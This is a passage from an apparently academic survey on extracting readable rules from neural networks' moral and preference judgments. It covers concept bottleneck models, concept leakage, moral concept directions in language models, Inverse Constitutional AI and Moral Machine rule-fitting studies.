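*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* chooses rules by minimum description length, a principle that favours the shortest combined description of the rules and the data. This gives a rough test of whether an exception is worth adding. Listing one mistake among 1,000 cases takes about 10 bits, while writing an exception with two conditions, chosen from 50 yes-or-no features, takes about 13. Listing a single mistake therefore takes fewer bits than writing an exception for it, but an exception that corrects two mistakes saves about 7 bits.

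A more direct test uses cases that played no part in writing the exception. To count as a rule, an exception must apply to some of these new cases and raise fidelity on them. Suppose we have the network's verdicts on 1,000 unseen broken promises, and our default calls them all wrong. The table gives invented results for three possible exceptions:

| Breaking the promise is permissible if... | Unseen cases covered | Network permits | Network forbids | Change in fidelity |
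|---|---|---|---|---|
| it saves a life | 80 | 74 | 6 | +6.8 points |
| the promiser is under 30 | 40 | 19 | 21 | −0.2 points |
| the promise was to return a green umbrella on a Sunday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the cases an exception covers, those the network permits are corrected mistakes and those it forbids are new ones. Only the first exception passes. The umbrella exception merely fits one known case, while the age exception covers many new cases but doesn't match the network's decisions on them. When exceptions overlap, it is better to remove each one in turn from the finished list and measure how much fidelity falls.

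Testing an exception on only a few cases can make it look better or worse than it is. If the network permits half of the acts that an exception covers, the exception is worthless on average, but in a test of five cases it will still be right on at least four about 19% of the time. Someone who tries 20 such exceptions should expect nearly four to look useful, so the final test needs cases that nobody used to choose between them.

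A real exception can also fail because the sample contains too few relevant cases. This is likely for exceptions to exceptions and for exceptions about unusual kinds of people, such as the one researchers found for criminals in the Moral Machine survey of driverless-car dilemmas. In the table, the network forbids only six of the acts that save a life. Perhaps all six cause many more deaths than they prevent, but six cases are weak evidence for another level of exception. Researchers can test this by writing several hundred new cases in which breaking a promise saves one person, varying how many others die as a result, and checking whether the network's verdict changes where the exception predicts.

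## Stating rules over moral concepts

The rule about broken promises is short because English has the word "promise". People make promises by saying so, by signing, by nodding when asked, and sometimes by keeping quiet while someone else visibly relies on them. A rule that could mention only sounds and movements would have to list all of these, and the list might be endless. The length of a rule set can therefore depend more on its vocabulary, meaning the features or concepts it may mention, than on its form.

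### How one concept replaces many conditions

Suppose a hospital's records show whether a patient signed a form, said yes or nodded, and whether the patient was drugged, threatened or deceived, any of which voids consent. The rule "operating is permissible if the patient consented" has one condition. Stating it without the word "consented" takes three rules, one for each way of agreeing, and each must also exclude drugging, threats and deception, which makes 12 conditions in total. Suppose the surgeon must also be qualified, and there are three ways to qualify and three ways to lose the qualification. The rule then has two conditions if it uses the concepts "consented" and "qualified", but replacing them with the recorded facts takes nine rules of eight conditions each, or 72 conditions in total.

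The saving is smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to define the concepts. Each definition has six conditions, so the definitions and the rule together have 14, still far fewer than 72, because the rule refers to each definition instead of repeating it. But if there is always another way of consenting, or another kind of pressure that voids consent, nobody can finish the definition, and only the version that uses the concepts can be written down.

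Rules stated over raw pixels quickly become long. A fixed 8-by-8-pixel drawing of a cross can appear in 441 positions on a 28-by-28 grid. A rule that lists exact pixels needs 64 conditions for each position, or 28,224 in all, and a slightly different cross needs another list. In practice, people who want to use "cross" as a condition train a network to recognise crosses.

### Concept bottleneck models

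NeSyFOLD used whatever filters its network had formed and named them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model starts from concepts that people have chosen. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify 200 species of bird:

1. People label the training images with concepts. The X-rays had ten, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the birds had 112, such as wing colour and beak shape.
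2. A network learns to predict the concepts from the image.
3. A second, simpler model predicts the final answer from the concept scores alone. For birds, it gave each species a weighted sum of the scores.
4. A user can correct a concept, for instance by telling the model that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, and see how the answer changes.

Researchers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores from the already trained concept network. Joint training adjusts both parts at once and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the final answer.

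On the bird photographs, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grades, which makes this result less surprising.

Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a crow is labelled black-winged even if the photograph hides its wings. In that case the network can get the concept right only by first recognising the crow, although it is meant to identify the species from the concepts.

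All these figures are accuracies, since Koh and colleagues trained new networks on the correct answers. To describe an existing network, researchers would train the bottleneck on that network's answers and report fidelity. They may not need to label the concepts by hand, since models trained on images and text together have made this unnecessary for many tasks, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026).

### Concept directions in a trained network

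Another approach is to look for the concepts inside an already trained network. One common method takes a layer's average activity, as a list of numbers, for cases with a concept and subtracts the average for cases without it. Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activity is (4, 3) for cruel acts and (1, −1) for other acts. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new case with activity (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 for cruelty. Applying a cut-off to the score gives a yes-or-no condition that a rule can use.

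In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed directions like this in 14 language models for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions separated online posts that people had labelled with a concern from posts without that label, and adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral outputs. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) instead uses the weights of a linear probe as the direction. The probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, trained to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones.

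A probe can only detect what the network represents. Linear probes on Koh and colleagues' ordinary network got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for their bottleneck models. A probe for moral content can also detect something else, because moral sentences may differ from neutral ones in other ways.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested for this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concern morality, while others concern prudence, manners, taste, evidence or matters that involve no judgment of conduct. Internal features that had seemed to detect moral content turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. A rule with the condition "the moral feature is on" would therefore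 depend mostly on whether that word was present.

After five examples, the models identified the same standard at stake as human annotators for 81–92% of the prompts. But removing the direction that carried this information weakened their preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested. Removing ten attention heads from each model, components that bring in information from earlier words, had a much larger effect. It reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a standard ethics test by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random. These heads had the same role in moral judgments as in judgments about manners or prudence.

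A concept can be easy to read from a network and still have little effect on the network's verdicts, so researchers need to intervene on the concept's direction before they put it in a rule. Liga and colleagues tested the general category "moral", but directions for more specific concepts, such as cruelty or consent, may affect verdicts more.

### Logical rules over learned concepts

The weighted sum in a basic bottleneck model cannot express every rule. For example, an arctic fox has white fur or brown fur but not both, and no weighted sum of "white" and "brown" is high in exactly those two cases. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of logical gates between the concepts and the answer. Each gate combines two concepts, using an operation that training selects from 16 options, including "and", "implies" and "one or the other but not both". Each operation is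 a formula that accepts any scores from 0 to 1, which makes the gates trainable. The formula for "one or the other but not both" is a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when one score is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1.

| From concepts to answer | Birds | Animals | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of concept scores | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Concepts restricted to yes or no | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |
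| Small neural network | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logical gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |

Some of the learned gates are easy to understand, such as one representing the rule that if a ringed kingfisher has spotted wings, its upper parts are black. However, pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair. The rules a reader sees therefore depend partly on chance, and another run could produce different rules that are equally accurate. The model also computes its answer as a weighted sum of many gates, so no single gate explains the answer.

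*CLMN* (2025) learns rules over concepts in text, but acknowledges that its rule layer ignores most of the information in the network and that the rules would probably perform badly if used alone.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) use weighted features instead of gates for moral verdicts. They asked 101 people to judge acts such as killing, lying and stealing across 300 scenarios, with blame, support and neutral as the options. A program grouped the scenarios that people had judged similarly. A language model then listed features that the scenarios in each group shared, such as an armed attacker or explicit consent to euthanasia, and the program learned a weight for each feature.

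The predictions matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues asked language models directly. That 30% is a weak baseline, since random guessing among three answers would score 33%. The features, which were meant to be non-evaluative, left about two in five verdicts unpredicted. A better list of features might predict more, and researchers could fit the same kind of rule to a network's verdicts.

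### When concept scores carry extra information

A rule over concepts explains an answer only if the concept scores contain no information beyond the concepts themselves. Often they do contain more, which is called concept leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the two scores alone. Without leakage, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A digit that looks slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher score for 4, and these small differences carried information about the digit's shape.

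Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. If exactly one of those is positive, the third number decides the answer. A model given only the two true concept values would have an AUC of 0.875, meaning it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number, although their labels hadn't changed. In a moral network, a score labelled "consent" could carry information about money or injury in the same way, and a reader would think consent had decided the case.

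One test for leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no. Vemuri and colleagues found that models with yes-or-no concepts were 11.6 points less accurate on birds than models with graded scores. On one artificial data set in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy fell from 99.5% with graded scores to 48.6% with yes-or-no concepts. Such a loss isn't all due to leakage, because a score of 0.6 may properly express doubt about whether a concept is present. Rounding also doesn't guarantee that leakage is removed. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

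A stronger test replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should help a model that uses the concepts, and it will harm one that relies on extra information hidden in the predictions. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared pairs of models with almost equal accuracy on both the concepts and the final answer. The shortfall in the table is the number of points by which each model, when given the true concepts, scored below a model whose second part was trained on them.

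| Artificial data set | Final accuracy of both models | Shortfall, first model | Shortfall, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99% | 0 | 30.1 |
| dSprites | 96.5% | 0 | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 0 | 67.4 |

Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this. The test can still miss leakage, especially in models that represent each concept as a long list of numbers.

Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure the extra information directly. For each concept, the concepts–task leakage score is

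CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where y is the final answer, c the true concept and ĉ its predicted score. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of it a concept removes. Suppose the answer is "yes" when either of two concepts holds, and each holds half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the true value of the first removes 38% of the uncertainty. If its predicted score also reveals the second concept, it removes all of it, and the leakage score is 0.62. A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

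Published values are often much smaller. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the average concepts–task score for four designs ranged from 0.002 to 0.108. The lowest score, which indicates almost no leakage, belonged to a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes predicting the answer from the concepts least related to it, to see whether the concepts' learned scores predict it better than their true values do.

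*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 extra, unlabelled units. The larger model predicted the concepts almost as well and responded better to corrections. For a given species, the two models shared about four of their five most heavily weighted inputs.

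This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a tool that has to identify birds. But for someone who wants to know whether a network follows readable rules, the 26-point difference is the most important result, because it measures how much of the performance the named concepts could not provide. The leaky model's accuracy would be a misleading score for a rule that mentions only those concepts.

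### What shapelessness predicts

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" thick because they seem to both describe and evaluate an act, while "right" and "wrong" are thin. The shapelessness thesis concerns only what non-moral words can capture, and Tsu counts thick terms as moral. If the thesis is true, rules in raw features will keep failing on new cases. But it doesn't apply to "cruel acts are wrong", which has moral words on both sides, so a short, faithful rule over thick concepts is not evidence against it. Holism could still be a problem for such a rule if cruelty sometimes counted in an act's favour, but that would need a separate argument.

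Väyrynen doubts that failing to state a rule for a moral concept in raw features would reveal anything special about morality. Defenders of shapelessness often rely on examples like Little's. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while inflicting the pain of a spinal tap is not, and Little thinks we can't say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Väyrynen replies that this shows at most that "cruel" has no definition in other terms. Nonmoral terms raise similar problems. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red". Terms for anatomical structures may not match any pattern at a lower level, since disabling a gene may leave an animal's development unchanged while removing a few cells disrupts it.

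He also argues that many evaluative terms do have a non-moral shape once the context is fixed. Suppose the context settles that it is selfish to prefer some amount of happiness for yourself over an amount ten units larger for other people. Anyone who can compare the amounts can then apply the test without thinking about selfishness. A particularist may answer that choosing the threshold takes moral judgment. But researchers can find a network's threshold by varying the amounts and recording where its verdict changes.

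### Whether the detectors do the moral work

If a short rule over five moral concepts matched a network on 98% of unseen cases, there would be a good case for calling the rule a codification. Every rule uses words that its readers must already understand, and most adults can tell whether someone made a promise or gave consent. People who disagree about euthanasia can often agree that a particular patient asked for it. The match would also be a discovery about the network, since five concepts might easily have left half of its verdicts unexplained.

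The objection is that these rules leave the judgment to the concept detectors. The rule "wrong acts are impermissible" codifies nothing, and neither does "do what a good person would do". "Cruel acts are wrong" is more informative, but most of the moral judgment may lie in recognising that the teasing was cruel and the spinal tap wasn't, and the detector that does this is another network nobody has interpreted. Defining the concept in a sentence may not be enough, because language models can apply the same written principle differently.

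A successful detector would bear on shapelessness. Väyrynen quotes Debbie Roberts, who finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to apply a term like "cruel" without engaging with the evaluations behind it. A detector trained only on non-moral descriptions and labels would be such an outsider. If it classified new and varied cases as people do, that would count against Roberts's claim. A language model is a poor test because its training text is full of people's evaluations. Success would not establish a codification, though, because a large network can learn patterns too complex for people.

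The objection is weak for a concept like "the patient signed" and strong for one like "cruel". Researchers could measure this by asking people who haven't seen the network's verdicts to judge whether each concept is present, then applying the rule to their answers. If fidelity stays near 98%, people who have the concepts can apply the rule without the detectors, and leakage can't explain the match. If it falls to 70%, either the detectors were supplying information that the words don't convey, or people's concepts differ from the network's. Researchers can then extract a rule from each detector in plainer terms. A detector for consent might reduce to six conditions, as in the hospital example, while the one for cruelty might not reduce to any short rule.

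## Extracting written principles from preference data

A language model can write rules as ordinary sentences instead of building them from a fixed list of conditions or concepts. Researchers have mostly tried this on preference data, in which people compare two chatbot answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use such data to train and rank models, but the data usually don't include the reasons for people's choices.

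### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with the judgments and look for the list of at most n principles that maximises

agreement(people's choices, model M's choices after reading the list)

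Their program works as follows:

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and reports which answer it favours, or that it is not relevant.
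5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

A language model then uses the finished list of principles to choose between new pairs of answers. Its score measures accuracy because its choices are compared with people's choices. If the program were given a trained network's choices instead, the score would measure fidelity to that network.

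The accuracy is hard to interpret because the language model already has preferences. On the AlpacaEval data set, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues also reversed every choice in the data. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices, but when given constitutions extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices in unseen pairs. GPT-4o's existing preferences can't explain that improvement, so the constitutions must have carried information about the reversed choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

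Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, used a different control. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to follow one of five known principles, and lists of principles extracted from these data matched 92–94% of unseen choices. On real choices about harmlessness, extracted lists matched only about 61%, while a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, matched 56.6%. With 500 test pairs, chance could explain much of this gap. Some of the original program's principles were too specific to be useful, such as one about engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce.

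Even an accurate list of principles may not contain people's reasons for their preferences. Some constitutions for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, although Findeis and colleagues doubt that anyone consciously followed such a principle.

### Combining the principles

The same list of principles can favour different answers, depending on how the principles are combined. Suppose the list has three principles: prefer the more accurate answer, the shorter one and the more polite one. If answer A is more accurate but answer B is shorter and more polite, a majority vote among the principles favours B, while a priority order that puts accuracy first favours A.

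Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator decides whether each principle applies and, if so, which answer it favours. The executor turns these votes into a single choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that is given the whole list of principles, so how it weighs them is hidden.

Clifford and colleagues compared executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (votes by members of the public) and PRISM (conversations that often concern values or controversial topics). They used six language models on each data set, and each constitution had 30 principles. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs, with margins of error of about two to three points. The last column shows results for principles they had refined.

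| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of pairs. On the other 26.6%, the outcome depended on which of the two was used. Random choices would agree on 50% of pairs, so kappa is about 0.47. We can calculate from these figures that the judge alone matched the person's choice on 15.2% of pairs, the vote alone on 11.4%, and both on 49.3%.

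The judge may combine principles better than a vote does, or it may fill gaps in the list with its own preferences. One of the 18 combinations provides some evidence for the second explanation. More than half of the principles that DeepSeek v3.1 found for AlpacaEval applied to none of the 128 test pairs, and each pair received only about two votes on average from the 30 principles. The judge still matched 68.0% of choices, compared with 61.7% for the majority vote.

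Overfitting also explains part of the judge's lead on unseen pairs. Clifford and colleagues chose the principles that gave the majority vote its highest accuracy on the training data, where the vote scored 69.5% and the judge 66.4%. On unseen pairs, the vote's accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points and the judge's by about two.

### What a principle means to different models

The votes also depend on which model is used as the annotator. Clifford and colleagues took ten of the original principles from each model and had all six models apply them. Pairs of models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its results on this second question matched in only 80.5% of cases, even with the randomness of its output set to zero.

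The average combines very different levels of agreement. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78–80% of votes, close to the average model's agreement with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed with the others on only 65–67%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from weaker models, although the stronger models might also be more consistent with themselves than the average model is.

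Clifford and colleagues refined the principles by testing each one on a small sample and discarding those that rarely applied or were often wrong. A language model then rewrote the mediocre ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. One original principle favoured answers with "more specific hashtags", while a refined one favoured the most correct and complete essential information, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

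Refinement almost closed the gap in accuracy between the judge and the majority vote, and raised their agreement to 78.4%. Models agreed about as often as before on which answer a principle favoured (73.0%), but less often on whether it applied (80.9%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that the refined principles are less ambiguous but more complex. Some also contain open-ended exceptions that leave the reader to decide when detail becomes "excessive".

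A list of principles is a decision rule only if it includes a way to combine them. Before calling the list an explanation, researchers should collect votes on each principle separately and combine them with a transparent procedure, such as a majority vote. They can then compare the result with the language-model judge's choices, both with and without the list. If only the judge predicts the preference data well, its own preferences may explain its accuracy. Accurate predictions from the transparent procedure are better evidence for the list, although the votes still come from a language model.

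### Principles with explicit weights

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, combine features of the answers in a weighted sum. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", based on pairs where its value is high. Logistic regression gives each feature its weight in the sum, controlling for the answers' lengths.

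The weights reveal some surprising preferences. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. On each of five data sets, Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. They found that 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted people's choices.

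On a slightly different group of five data sets, the features achieved on average 67% of the improvement over chance achieved by a reward model, a network trained to predict people's choices. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, a data set about helpful and harmless answers. These predictions used the numerical features rather than the sentences describing them. When a language model applied the descriptions to new pairs, the average correlation between its answers and the features was only 0.33, although this includes descriptions that Movva and colleagues later discarded. Using the descriptions with the same weights would therefore probably give less accurate predictions.

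*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) applied a similar idea to moral dilemmas. A language model suggested reasons for choosing each action and condensed them into ten dimensions, including privacy, efficiency and respect for tradition. Each of 450 people then chose the "more ethical or understandable" of two actions 20 times, and the researchers fitted separate weights for each person. Among participants who gave no other feedback, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than ten random directions in the same numerical space.

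Letting other participants correct the model's inferences about them improved accuracy by a further 2.3 to 4.5 points. But in a parallel study of film choices, people who could only confirm or remove inferences preferred the resulting profile even though it predicted no better. People's approval of a rule is therefore weak evidence that it describes their choices. One of the ten moral dimensions, "moral integrity", also leaves much of the judgment to whoever scores it.

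### Explaining a model's own choices

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract written rules from a model's decisions, so their scores do measure fidelity. They studied Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that classify text as harmful or harmless.

The method first explains individual decisions. For example, one model wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A second language model proposes concepts for and against that classification, such as "cutting off heads" and "culinary context". LIME, the local method that makes small changes to a case, identifies the words that most affected the decision, and the program discards concepts that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the model classified the question as harmful because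 it mentioned cutting off heads, despite the culinary context. Finally, the program merges similar concepts from many explanations into general rules.

Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across the two models and seven data sets. The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those data sets consist of harmful requests. A rule that classified everything as harmful would also score well on them if the model usually classified those requests as harmful. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. There, the rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of cases and Llama Guard on 60%.

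Gajcin and colleagues also gave the XSTest rules to nine people and asked them to predict a model's decision on ten requests. These participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for nine people who saw rules from an older method based on single words. Gajcin and colleagues concede that participants struggled to understand the rules, but the rules' fidelity on XSTest was so low that even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many mistakes. The study is also too small to show with much confidence that either group did better than guessing.

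### Whether human rulebooks are different

A defender of written constitutions can reply that human rulebooks also need interpretation, and that requiring a code to work without it would exclude almost everything people call a code. Judges disagree about what a statute means, and few statutes specify how to settle every conflict between their provisions. McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* supports a similar reply by arguing that even continuing "add 2" depends on shared human responses.

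A list of principles can count as explicit rules even if a reader has to interpret it. But legal systems limit how much depends on the particular reader, through precedents, appeals and conventions for interpreting statutes. A list of 30 principles has none of these unless someone adds them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that changing the interpretive strategy can substantially alter a language model's behaviour even when the rule and the case stay the same. Researchers could therefore add instructions for interpreting the list, but they would have to count them towards its length.

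Researchers can measure whether a list settles cases for its readers. As with open exceptions, they can compare people who predict a network's verdicts using the list with people who predict them without it. If the list settles cases, its readers should agree much more often than the others, both with one another and with the network. The most informative cases are those where the network's verdicts differ from most people's, just as the reversed choices were the most informative for GPT-4o.

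## Fitting short rules to moral judgments: the Moral Machine and kidney allocation

One attempt to fit short rules to moral judgments uses data from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. In each dilemma a car is about to hit one group, and the player decides whether it should stay in its lane or swerve and kill another group. The game draws the groups from 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. Players in more than 200 countries have made about 40 million decisions.

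Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used the 12,478,340 choices in which the car was empty and pedestrians were on both sides. They fitted a series of simple models and a neural network to 80% of these choices and tested them on the rest.

### Adding up weights

The simple models give each side a value and predict that players will usually save the side with the higher one:

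v(side) = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

The first sum adds up the characters on that side, where nᵢ stands for the characters of kind i and uᵢ is their weight. The second adds moral principles. If principle m applies to the side, fₘ is 1 and the side gains or loses λₘ. The probability that a player saves the left side is then

P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

Two sides of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A side whose value is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose value is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Each principle counts toward the decision but doesn't settle it alone.

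| Model | Weights | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 1 | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, one for animals | 2 | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each kind of character | 20 | 73.2% |
| The same plus two principles | 22 | 76.3% |
| The same plus six problem types | 28 | 77.1% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 77.4% |

Of the two principles, one penalises a side if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other penalises a side if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The network received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way. It did worse than the simple models with small samples, and did better only when the sample reached around 100,000 choices.

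### Finding the missing rules

Agrawal and colleagues found the six problem types by studying the network's successes:

1. For each dilemma, they compared the share of players who saved the left side with the predictions of the rules and the network.
2. They picked out the dilemmas where the network came much closer than the rules.
3. They looked through these by hand and named what groups of them had in common.
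4. They added this as a new feature, refitted the weights and could then start again.

In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. 77.9% of players saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the rules predicted only 41.1%, because the penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

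We can use the formula to calculate the correction needed. A probability of 0.411 means that the rules put the woman 0.36 behind the cat, while the players' choices put her 1.26 ahead, so she needs a bonus of 1.62. Agrawal and colleagues list four more dilemmas of this kind, with a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a man and an old woman, and each needs a bonus of between 1.5 and 1.9. A single new principle, that people come before animals when the choice is between them, therefore corrects all five fairly well.

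Another group of errors came from dilemmas in which the sides differed mainly in age. Players favoured the young much more than the rules predicted. Both groups of errors matched problem types that the game's designers had used to generate dilemmas. The other four types were more lives against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status. Adding all six types to the rules closed most of the remaining gap between the rules and the network.

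Agrawal and colleagues also gave the problem types to the network as extra inputs. This helped when the network had little training data but made no difference when it had a lot, so they infer that with enough data the network had already learned to construct the types. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody examined the network's internals, and it might have reached the same predictions in another way.

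### Exceptions to the new rules

The improved rules still made systematic errors. When all the people in a dilemma were criminals, players either favoured the animals or saved the criminals by a small margin. This is an exception to the principle of putting people before animals, which itself overrides two other principles, much like the nested exceptions of default rules. The penalty for swerving also needed a different weight in dilemmas about sex or fitness than in dilemmas about age.

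Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, continued the search with 15,226,477 choices. They now measured the rules' errors against the network's predictions instead of the players' choices. Let f be people's true tendency in a dilemma, g the rules' prediction and y the observed choices, which equal f plus random noise with variance σ². Then

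E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The last term has nothing to do with the quality of the rules, but the largest errors in a big data set will mostly be cases where the noise was large. The largest error came from a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. In the data, 99.4% of 649 players chose to kill the people, but only 11% to 26% did so in 44 very similar dilemmas. The rules had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so comparing the two showed that the rules needed little correction, and an exception for this dilemma would have fitted them to noise.

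Over four rounds, the rules' accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's, while the number of weights grew from 22 to 211. These figures come from a different selection of choices, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The first round, which added the six problem types, had already reached 76.0% with 28 weights, so the other 183 weights added less than one percentage point.

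A few well-chosen features worked slightly better than many. Agrawal and colleagues used a program that started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the original ones, and deleted those that made no clear difference. The resulting model had 181 features and reached 75.8%, slightly below the model with 28 weights that included the problem types.

Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable, and each of its weights has a readable label, but the labels are easy to misread. Most of the preference for people is captured by a separate feature for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.034, so the dog's higher individual weight (0.333, against 0.271 for an old man) does not mean that players valued the dog more. Few people could learn and apply 211 such weights, so the version with 28 is a better candidate for a codification.

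To check whether the exceptions were real, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for new experiments. Participants saved a criminal instead of a dog 63–78% of the time, compared with 79–91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant, which is strong evidence for an exception. But most participants still saved the criminal in every condition, compared with only 37–56% in the Moral Machine data. The rule "Save people before animals, unless they are criminals" would therefore wrongly predict what most of the new participants chose. Giving criminals a smaller bonus than other people would describe both groups better, and a weighted sum can express this more easily than a yes-or-no exception.

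A second exception was that Moral Machine players were more lenient towards children crossing illegally when no adult was with them. The new experiment found a difference in three of the four conditions where Agrawal and colleagues expected one, but their tables show opposite effects in the two data sets, possibly because of a labelling error. The experiment confirmed the third exception in all four predicted conditions. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man instead of a woman, or a large person instead of an athlete, participants treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally.

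### Disagreement as a ceiling on accuracy

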